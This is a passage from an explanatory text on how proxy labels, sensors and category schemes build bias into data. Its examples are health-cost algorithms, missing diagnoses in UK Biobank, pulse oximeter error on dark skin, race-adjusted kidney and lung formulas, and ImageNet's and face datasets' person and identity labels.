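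Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this defence. Saving money was one aim of the programme, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how accurately they predicted costs. Governments also use risk scores to decide how much to pay insurers for each member, and for that purpose cost isn't a proxy, because they want to know expected costs.

The defence is weaker when the score determines who gets a nurse. The software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. Even a payer that cared only about money would want to find costs that the programme could prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes don't lower costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent crises that lead to emergency care, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs would therefore have suited a money-saving payer better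 than predicting total costs, and would also have led to more Black patients being selected.

It is a value judgement whether places should go to the sickest patients, those with the most preventable emergencies or those whose inclusion would save the most money. The three labels predict one another fairly well, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them. Replacing costs with a count of conditions is also a value judgement, because a simple count gives a mild condition the same weight as a disabling one.

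New York's regulators, however, called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" in a letter to UnitedHealth, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Some of the industry has since accepted the criticism. In slides from 2023, the American Academy of Actuaries warns that low costs may reflect poor access to care, and that predicting costs can give people with greater needs lower priority.

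Others argue that a cost label can be safe with the right inputs. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models sold by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. The models predict costs without using past costs as an input, a choice that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' results also support. The test compared 135,247 Black members of Medicare with an equal number of White members of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores, the two groups had almost the same number of chronic conditions (21.5 and 21.7 in one model).

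This is weak evidence that leaving out past costs removes the bias. In the Medicare sample, Black and White members had almost the same average number of recorded conditions, but Black members cost about 7% more. The spending gap behind the bias at Obermeyer's hospital was not apparent in these averages, so there may have been little bias to remove. The test also counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims, the same source as the models' inputs. Rode and Leida acknowledge that it could not detect a racial difference in undiagnosed conditions.

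### Diagnoses as a proxy for disease

A diagnosis code is also an indirect measure of disease, though it seems much closer to the disease than a bill does. It usually enters a patient's record only after the patient has seen a doctor, had a test and received a result that the doctor thought worth recording.

Surveys that test everyone's blood can reveal people whose diabetes has never been diagnosed. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used data on 18,000 people from an American survey of this kind. They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, then compared its predictions with a label based on both diagnoses and blood tests. The model underestimated the risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. The researchers suggest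 that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison using UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and tested their blood whether or not a doctor saw any need. The comparison covers the 186,449 participants who had at least a year of earlier records from a general practice.

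The researchers looked for blood results in the range for three conditions. For diabetes they used HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and for anaemia they used haemoglobin. For chronic kidney disease they required two separate markers of kidney function to be low. They then checked whether the participant had reported the condition, had an earlier diagnosis or, for diabetes and anaemia, had a relevant prescription.

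| Condition | Participants with a result in the disease range | Share with no record of the condition | Share of those unrecorded who gained a record within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

Because a single blood result does not establish a diagnosis, a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline one needs no record. Some of the anaemia figures fit this explanation. Only 23% of participants with haemoglobin just below the threshold had anaemia recorded within five years, compared with 54% of those furthest below it. Low results also often went away. Several years later, UK Biobank retested 452 people who still had no record of anaemia, and only 26% were still in the anaemia range.

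However, borderline results cannot explain all the missing records. About half of the participants with the lowest haemoglobin had no record when they enrolled. Some participants without a record later had two abnormal results, at least 90 days apart, at their own general practice. Only 24% of those who still had no record at the second result gained one within a year.

### Training on diagnoses and on blood tests

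Jeong and colleagues next measured how much the missing diagnoses impaired a model that chooses which undiagnosed people to test. They trained models on the same information from medical records but with different labels. Some models learned to predict existing diagnoses, and others learned to predict the blood results of people without a diagnosis. No model received the blood results as an input. Each model then ranked undiagnosed people who were not in its training data, and the researchers counted how many of the top 10% had blood results in the disease range.

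The models trained on existing diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than the models trained on blood results. For more serious anaemia, the gap grew to 48%. The diagnosis models were still useful. To find each case of anaemia, a clinic would need 15 tests with the diagnosis model, 11 with the blood-test model and 33 if it tested people at random.

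These figures come from gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. A simpler method, logistic regression, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney disease, logistic regression showed a gap of 17% with a smaller set of inputs. It showed no gap with the full set, but the blood-test model performed poorly on that set.

The two kinds of model were also trained on data from different people, because only the diagnosis models' training data included diagnosed patients. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained more models on the same people as the diagnosis models, but also counted anyone with a disease-range blood result as a case. With gradient boosting, the diagnosis models found 8% to 20% fewer cases than these new models. Missing diagnoses therefore account for a substantial part of the original gap, though perhaps not all of it.

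### Why later diagnoses are a poor yardstick for anaemia

A hospital that can't test everyone's blood could judge a model by whether the people it selects receive a diagnosis later. This works fairly well for diabetes, because most people with undiagnosed diabetes are diagnosed within five years. Most people with undiagnosed anaemia are not, so when the model correctly selects one of them, the selection usually won't be counted as correct.

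Later diagnoses also include many people who became ill after the prediction. About 9,200 participants were first recorded as having anaemia within five years of enrolling, but only about 15% of them were in the anaemia range at enrolment.

Testing the anaemia models against a different outcome reversed their ranking. Jeong and colleagues scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model trained on blood results scored 0.71 at identifying low haemoglobin and 0.63 at predicting a diagnosis within five years. A model trained on later diagnoses scored 0.63 and 0.70 on the same two tests. Of the gradient-boosting models trained on the four main labels, the best on each test was the worst on the other. A hospital that compared the models on later diagnoses would have chosen the wrong one for finding people who were already anaemic.

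### Which patients the records miss

Jeong and colleagues found that records missed anaemia less often in disadvantaged groups. The usual expectation is that records miss illness more often in these groups, as the American diabetes data suggest. Participants with low haemoglobin were more likely to have a record of anaemia when they enrolled if they were non-white or from deprived areas. Among those without a record, 36% of participants from the most deprived areas gained one within five years, compared with 25% from the least deprived. The figures were 44% for non-white participants and 30% for white participants.

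Differences in severity did not explain this. Removing the codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease, which are more common in non-white participants, reduced the ethnic difference only from 14 to 11 percentage points. People who had a blood test in the year before enrolment were also more likely to gain a record, but the differences remained after adjustment for these tests. The data cannot show why the differences arose. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

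The direction of the bias affected who benefited from a better label. Among people with unrecorded anaemia-range results, the model trained on diagnoses found 55% of non-white participants but only 18% of white participants. Training on blood results raised these figures to 58% and 28%, so most of the benefit went to white participants.

For diabetes, the benefit went to non-white participants instead. Training on blood results raised the share of their cases that the model found from 32% to 89%, while the share for white participants stayed at about 18%. The model did this by selecting 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, although only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. Some of the difference may come from the test, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Adjusting every medical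 dataset on the assumption that it under-records illness in minorities would have made the anaemia model worse.

### Correcting for missing diagnoses

Methods known as positive–unlabelled learning treat people without a diagnosis as unknown instead of healthy. Let g be the probability that a person with certain characteristics has a record of the condition. Let c be the probability of a record among similar people who have the condition, which is the record's sensitivity for that kind of person. The probability p that the person has the condition is then g/c. If the person has no record, the probability is

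(p − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of having a recorded diagnosis of some condition. If doctors record 80% of cases among people like the first, that person has a 12.5% chance of having the condition, which falls to 2.8% if no diagnosis is recorded. If doctors record only 40% of cases among people like the second, the figures are 25% and 16.7%. A model trained on recorded diagnoses would rank the two equally, although if neither has a recorded diagnosis, the second is six times as likely to have the condition.

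A standard version of the method assumes that c is the same for everyone. This raises the estimated risks but leaves people in the same order of risk, so it would not change whom a hospital tests. A useful correction requires information about how c varies from person to person, which the records alone cannot provide.

Jeong and colleagues could estimate c from the blood tests. With logistic regression and a reduced set of inputs, the correction raised the number of anaemia cases found per 1,000 tests from 57 to 74, about as many as the 73 found by training directly on blood results. With gradient boosting, it raised the number from 67 to 81, but direct training found 90. When the researchers used blood results from only a tenth of the training participants, direct training was still better for anaemia and about equally good for the other two conditions. The correction never clearly beat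 direct training, so builders who have an independent measurement for some patients should first try using it as the label.

### How a proxy fails, and the signs of it

Someone has to act before a condition or event becomes a record. A patient makes an appointment, a doctor orders a test or a police officer makes an arrest. The record becomes a misleading proxy when those actions depend on something other than what it is meant to measure, such as where a person lives or how often they see a doctor.

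A model can learn these dependencies if its inputs contain traces of them. Jeong and colleagues showed how strong the traces can be by using other information in the records to predict which participants with blood test results in the diabetes range already had a diagnosis. In the tenth of participants with the lowest predictions, 20% had been diagnosed, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. Some of the predictive information, such as extra appointments, probably resulted from the diagnosis. When builders test the model against the same proxy, it scores better for having learned who gets a record. This may be why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others.

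The clearest sign of trouble is that groups with equal model scores differ on a measure that did not come from the same records. In the health-cost case, that measure was laboratory results, although doctors had chosen whom to test. UK Biobank's blood tests did not have that problem. Builders who have no such measure can train a second model on another plausible label. If the two models are about equally accurate but select very different people, who gets help depends on the choice of label, and someone should have to justify that choice.

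The timing of data can also reveal a proxy. Jeong and colleagues cite a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed much worse when researchers tested it only on data from before treatment began. Part of its apparent performance had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. For university admissions, acceptable outcomes might include grades and employment after graduation, while an unacceptable one might be the applicant's race. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. Failing is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. A pass depends on which outcomes the builders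 consider acceptable. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, predicted health costs well, so it could have passed if its builders had counted costs as an acceptable outcome.

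## Sensors, cameras and medical devices

Most sensors detect something other than the quantity of interest, such as light, and convert it into a reading with a formula that the manufacturer fitted on a group of people. If later users differ from that group in a way that affects the signal, their readings will be wrong. Sensor data can therefore be biased even though nobody has to decide whether an illness is worth recording, as they do with diagnosis codes.

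The best-studied example is the pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger. It estimates blood oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that transports oxygen) in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Testing a blood sample from an artery is more accurate, but drawing the sample is painful and the result shows the level at only one moment.

### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a percentage

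The clip shines red light, with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres, and infrared light, at about 940, through the fingertip to a detector. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and slightly less infrared. Skin and bone absorb light too, but only the blood in the arteries changes with each heartbeat. For each colour, the device therefore divides the change during a pulse by the average amount of light, and then compares the two results:

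R = (change in red / average red) / (change in infrared / average infrared)

The last step, as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) set out in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, converts this ratio into a reading:

reading = C1 − C2 × R

The manufacturer finds the constants C1 and C2 by giving healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen, taking blood samples along the way, and fitting a line that relates R to the oxygen saturation measured in the samples. In a common textbook version, C1 is 110 and C2 is 25, so an R of 0.64 gives a reading of 94% and an R of 0.60 gives 95%.

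Benner and colleagues argue that melanin, the main skin pigment, raises the reading because the light sources in commercial oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. If melanin blocked a third of the red light at every wavelength, it would shrink both the pulse and the average by a third, and the division would cancel the effect. But melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the red band more strongly, so the light that gets through has a longer average wavelength, at which blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This makes R smaller and the reading higher.

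About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration group have light skin, so a pulse oximeter's calibration constants allow for the small shift that light skin causes. People with more melanin get oxygen readings that are too high. If most of the volunteers had dark skin, light-skinned people would get readings that are too low. On this account, changing the mix of volunteers only changes who gets which error, and the remedy is a light source with a single wavelength. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, reports that the pigment bias was no longer evident with a laser device.

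Animal evidence supports part of this explanation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) compared dark and pale skin on the same animals, using Hampshire pigs, which have both. Under dark skin, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, a laboratory study, found that weak blood flow and low oxygen also contributed to the error.

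### Comparing the readings with blood samples

In 2020, researchers drew wide attention to the problem by using hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. For oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which often reassure doctors, they counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%.

| Source of records | Patients | Dangerously low oxygen among Black patients' readings | Among White patients' readings |
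|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 276 Black, 1,333 White | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 1,050 Black, 7,342 White | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

In one study of patient records, pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. But the records listed patients' race, not their skin colour, and covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood sample. The oximeter reading and the blood sample could also be taken up to ten minutes apart, and oxygen levels can change in that time. Later studies took both measurements at the same time and measured skin colour with an instrument.

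The largest of these is Martin, Doidge and colleagues' *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). It tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to Covid patients to use at home. Staff at 24 intensive care units collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients. At the same blood oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

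A one-point gap matters near a threshold. The home scheme told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices gave readings above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin.

Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms. All five oximeter models read too low when oxygen was high, so darker skin made readings more accurate at those levels. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. But for someone at home deciding whether to go to hospital, a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary trip.

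Other prospective studies found smaller effects or none. *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) summarises a San Francisco study of 631 intensive care patients, in which readings were typically 1.7 points too low. The adjusted difference between patients with dark and light skin was 0.5 points. A fifth of the readings were too high, and these were more likely in patients with dark skin.

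Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three devices on 100 Brazilian patients and found no evidence that skin colour affected the readings, but only ten patients were in the darkest group. For two of the devices, the estimated gap between dark and light skin on the hand was about two points, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way. The results are therefore compatible with both no effect and a larger effect than the English study found.

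Studies of how skin tone affects oxygen readings often include too few dark-skinned participants. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 systematic review, covered 18 prospective clinical studies, nine of which reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of those nine had 400 participants, only one of whom had dark skin. The evidence that readings run higher on dark skin is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how much higher, because the difference varies with the device, the patient's blood flow and the true oxygen level.

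### What regulators ask manufacturers to test

The international standard for oximeters requires data from only ten people and has no requirements on skin tone. It relies on one measure of accuracy, the root mean square error, or ARMS:

ARMS = √(mean error² + standard deviation of the errors²)

ARMS barely reflects differences in mean error between groups. Benner and colleagues used pooled results from recent studies in which the mean error was 0.44 points for White patients and 1.16 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 3.80 and 4.48. If the mean error for White patients rose to 1.16 while the standard deviation stayed at 3.80, ARMS would rise only from 3.83 to 3.97.

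In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, testing on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, researchers searched the FDA's published clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

A stricter draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. It also calls for an ARMS below 3% and limits the difference in mean error between groups to 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85% and 3.5 points when it is from 70% to 85%. Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too generous because, in their own study, gaps of that size or smaller were associated with large differences in missed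 cases.

The draft had still not taken effect in late 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which the FDA will do if resources permit. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. Manufacturers can still advertise overall accuracy. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. That is a good result, but an overall figure could conceal a gap of one percentage point between groups.

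### From the finger to the training data

Hospital records usually contain nothing that would reveal a wrong pulse oximeter reading. An arterial blood sample can be used to check the reading, but Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study of emergency patients with a chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had one taken. Other tools and rules then use the oximeter reading. A common emergency triage protocol requires a reading for every patient with breathing problems, and Medicare accepts one as evidence that a patient qualifies for oxygen at home. Researchers validated a severity score for blood clots in the lungs using blood samples, but popular online versions accept oximeter readings instead.

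Oximeter readings affect the severity score for sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during the night. Under one common rule, a breathing disturbance counts towards the score only if the oximeter shows a 4% drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two large American cohorts whose airflow had also been recorded. The share of airflow disturbances that met the rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

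A score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. Among Black participants it was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. This suggests the oxygen rule misses clinically important disturbances, although the study could not compare each drop in the oxygen reading with a blood sample. A model trained to predict the oxygen-based score would learn this error and rate Black patients' apnoea as milder than it is.

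A model may reproduce only part of the error in its training labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from breathing, using oximeter readings as the labels. The labels were higher on average for Black people than for white people, but the model's predictions differed less between the two groups. Breathing probably gave the model little information about skin colour, so it could not easily learn the difference. But if the oximeters were wrong, a test against their readings would count the model's better predictions for Black people as mistakes.

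Oximeter bias is harder to trace in intensive care scores. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) adds up points for failing organs, and its lung component uses the oxygen pressure in arterial blood. When there is no blood sample, researchers can estimate that pressure from the oximeter reading. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that do this. A reading that is too high would then make the lungs seem healthier than they are.

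Yet SOFA can also overestimate Black patients' risk of death. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that, among 95,549 intensive care patients, Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. Oximeters that read too high cannot explain this, because they would lower Black patients' scores. Where the score relies on oximeter readings, correcting only those readings could increase the overestimate of Black patients' risk.

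The amount of harm the readings have caused is less certain. UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin* reports an estimate that the errors could have delayed Black patients' Covid treatment by 4.5 hours. Patients with undetected low oxygen tend to have worse outcomes, but *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm.

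### Cameras

Cameras also have settings that someone chose by looking at particular people. From the 1950s, photo laboratories adjusted their colour printers with Kodak reference cards, which for decades usually showed a white woman. Technicians tuned the colours until her skin looked right, and darker faces often lost detail. Later cards showed a wider range of people, and manufacturers improved their film.

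Digital cameras set the exposure automatically, aiming for a brightness chosen by the manufacturer. A setting that suits a pale face in front of a bright wall can leave a dark face underexposed. The face then has less detail and relatively more noise, and brightening the image afterwards cannot restore detail the sensor did not capture. Adding more photographs of dark-skinned people taken in the same way would not solve the problem.

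### Scales for recording skin tone

Researchers need a record of skin tone to look for errors like these, and race is a poor substitute. In the Brazilian study, 79 of the 100 patients described themselves as white, but the measuring instrument classed 65 patients' hands as brown or dark.

| | Fitzpatrick scale | Monk scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Six | Ten |
| Original purpose | Choosing safe doses of ultraviolet light in skin treatment | Representing a wide range of skin tones, including in images |
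| Basis | How easily the skin burns and tans | Which colour sample looks closest to the skin |

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to classify skin by how it reacts to the sun. It originally covered only white skin, and types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later. AI researchers adopted the scale because it was familiar, and they often assigned types from photographs, which don't show how someone's skin reacts to the sun. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a newer scale, which Google released in 2022 for testing image software.

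People apply the Monk scale fairly consistently, and the FDA's draft describes agreement between raters as high. In the research it cites, people's ratings of photographs generally matched an expert's. But raters from different parts of the world differed systematically, so the skin tones recorded in a dataset depend partly on where its annotators live. Martin and colleagues are more sceptical of colour charts in general. They cite research on how an interviewer's race affects the skin tone recorded, and other research on how accurately people report their own Fitzpatrick type.

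A colour-measuring instrument avoids the human judgement. It records lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*), from which researchers calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

On the individual typology angle (ITA) scale for skin colour, values above 55° count as very light and values below −30° as dark. These thresholds don't specify which patch of skin to measure. Barros and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.23) between the ITA on the back of the hand and the ITA on the underside of the fingertip. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for a Monk skin tone rating and an ITA at the forehead, and another ITA where the sensor touches the skin.

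### Race corrections in software

If oximeters read too high for Black patients, using software to subtract the average excess would not make the devices equally good at detecting low oxygen in Black and White patients, as *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) explains. In the pooled figures from Benner and colleagues' model, the chance that true saturation is below 88% when the device reads 94% is 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients. Subtracting each group's mean error would reduce these figures to about 9% and 6%. The remaining gap comes from the wider spread of errors among Black patients, which subtraction cannot change.

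Two other common tests did include race corrections for decades. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Its software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and many American clinics lowered that value by 10% to 15% for Black patients. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres and the uncorrected expected value is 4.0 litres. The result is 75% of the expected value, which may count as impaired. With a 15% correction, the expected value falls to 3.4 litres and the result rises to 88%, which looks healthy.

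Doctors use a formula to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplication was given 20.9, and so could not yet start accumulating waiting time.

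Supporters of the corrections could point to the studies behind the formulas, in which Black participants had smaller lung volumes on average at the same height, and higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Ignoring these differences could label healthy people as ill, rule them out as kidney donors, deny them lung surgery or some jobs, and lead doctors to prescribe doses that are too low.

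Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that clinics had no consistent way to classify people of mixed ancestry. Also, an average difference between groups does not show whether the difference is harmless. If pollution, poverty or dangerous work had damaged the lungs of the Black people in the reference group, the lung correction treated that damage as normal.

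In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. Its developers did not simply delete the multiplier, but refitted the formula to data from all patients. Tests against directly measured kidney function show how each choice distributed the error:

| Formula using creatinine | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
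| 2009 formula with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula is less accurate for patients who are not Black, and for Black patients it replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether missing kidney disease is worse than a false alarm, and on who should bear the errors. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the gap between the groups, so part of the dispute came from relying on creatinine alone.

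After the change, the American transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging about two years.

In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral reference values for lung function tests. Researchers estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine the following year that the switch would increase diagnoses of one broad type of lung impairment by 141% among Black Americans and reduce them by 69% among White Americans. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The old and new reference values predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

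Old medical records still contain race-adjusted kidney estimates. If a team trains a model on estimates from 2015, race still affects the data even after the team deletes the race column, because the estimates already include the multiplier. If the records span the change of formula, some Black patients' kidneys will seem to worsen suddenly even though their blood results stayed the same. To avoid this instrument effect, the team can recalculate every estimate from the original creatinine results, if the hospital kept them.

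## Categories, cut-offs and the value judgements in them

Under the 2009 kidney formula, a patient with one Black parent had to count as either Black or not Black, and the result did not show that someone had made that choice. Every form and labelling scheme can record only the distinctions it offers, and a person who fits none of the options usually gets the nearest one. An "other" box helps a little, because it records that the list did not fit.

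Making a list of categories longer doesn't remove the value judgements in it, because somebody still has to decide which differences deserve an entry. One of the longest lists in machine learning had serious flaws.

### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image recognition programs. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The categories included 2,832 kinds of person. The builders gathered candidate photographs for each category and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to verify them.

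The scheme depended on two assumptions. The first was that a good list of English nouns is also a good list of labels for photographs. A dictionary needs entries for slurs because it describes how people use words, but a dataset that uses a slur as a label applies it to the person in the picture. The second assumption was that a photograph can show what kind of person someone is. A photograph can show that someone is scuba diving, but not that they are in debt.

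The builders wrote that workers make mistakes and disagree, especially about subtle categories, and they set up quality control to deal with both. But the workers only judged whether a photograph fitted a given category, so even careful answers could not reveal that the category should not exist.

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's person categories and found racial slurs, misogynistic terms and other insults. After their article appeared, ImageNet's creators removed some of the categories (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, 2021). *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviewed the 2,832 person categories for whether the word was safe to apply to a person and for its "imageability", meaning how readily it brings a picture to mind. It concluded that at most 158 of them, fewer than 6%, should stay. Of those, 139 had at least 100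 images.

These tests involve judgements too. "Bridegroom" got an imageability score of 5.0, the same as "scuba diver". A high score means that the raters could picture a bridegroom, but bridegrooms dress differently from one country to another, so people elsewhere might picture a different one.

The clean-up also made no changes to the most widely used part of ImageNet, a set of 1,000 categories from an annual competition. Its only person categories were bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver, and the clean-up kept all three. People still appear by chance in photographs of pets, household objects and sports, which have no person label. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels of another dataset, TinyImages, which also took its categories from WordNet and is no longer online.

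### Gender and race fields in face data

Face datasets often record people's gender or race so that programs can learn to guess them or researchers can compare error rates between groups. Dataset creators tend to present both as natural or unchangeable characteristics, according to earlier research cited by Scheuerman and colleagues. In the datasets these researchers examined, gender always had exactly two values.

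Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in such a dataset are neither men nor women. Annotators will record each of them as one or the other. A program that reproduces all 1,000 labels then scores 100%. Nobody can use the dataset to find out how the program treats those 10 people, because nothing in the data identifies them.

A gender field may not contain what its name suggests. An annotator who looks at a photograph records how the person looks to that annotator. This could be the right record for studying how strangers treat people based on appearance, but a program that has to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" needs the person's own answer.

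Racial categories can vary even within a single project. The Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE), a collection of photographs of children's faces, describes the children as Caucasian, African American, Asian, Latino or South Asian. It describes the students who rated the photographs as African American, Asian, White or Latino, with 9% who chose "Other" or gave no answer. A student of Indian descent therefore has to pick "Asian" or "Other", although a child of the same descent would be listed as South Asian. A researcher comparing the raters with the children could merge the two Asian groups of children, but could not identify the South Asian students.

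Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the best-known challenge to face datasets when they found that several widely used ones contained very few darker-skinned women. A board-certified surgical dermatologist provided the skin labels for their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They still used only two gender categories, but they acknowledged this as a limitation, which few others did.

Deleting identity fields from a dataset would keep people from being misclassified in it, but it would also have prevented Buolamwini and Gebru's discovery, since nobody can count the darker-skinned women in a collection without deciding who belongs in that group. A crude category can therefore be worth keeping for an audit even if no program should predict it. There is less reason to keep it if the dataset's users will treat it as a fact about each person.

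### Words that describe and judge at once

Many labels both describe and evaluate, unlike "scuba diver", which only describes. Philosophers call the ideas behind such labels thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams. Someone who calls a comment toxic is describing its content and also judging it to be bad. "Offensive", "healthy" and "need" work in the same way. To say that a patient needs a nurse is to say that the patient has certain symptoms and that someone ought to do something about them.

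In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Scientific findings are often mixed claims. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Evidence can support or undermine this, but only after someone has decided what it means for a life to go well. "Replies are more toxic than original posts" is also a mixed claim, because defining "toxic" requires a value judgement.

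The researcher who makes such a claim may never have made the value judgement personally. Alexandrova points out that many follow the procedure of their field, such as asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Similarly, a machine learning team that downloads a dataset with a "toxic" column adopts its creators' judgement of what counts as toxic.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep values out of science. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging the thing by it, from estimating how far it has the features that some ideal requires. In his view, scientists should only estimate. They could say, "If toxicity means a personal insult or a threat, then replies are more toxic", without taking a position on whether toxicity means that.

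Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition after the "if". Scientists could use the community's own definition, but communities disagree, and any way of settling the disagreement relies on values. They could report results for every definition, but there are too many, and narrowing them down also takes a value judgement. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but she thinks this fails because such choices recur throughout the research and because knowing the facts helps people make them well. For example, researchers who know how people fare years after a divorce may come to see it as an opportunity for growth as well as a loss, and so measure how people cope long afterwards.

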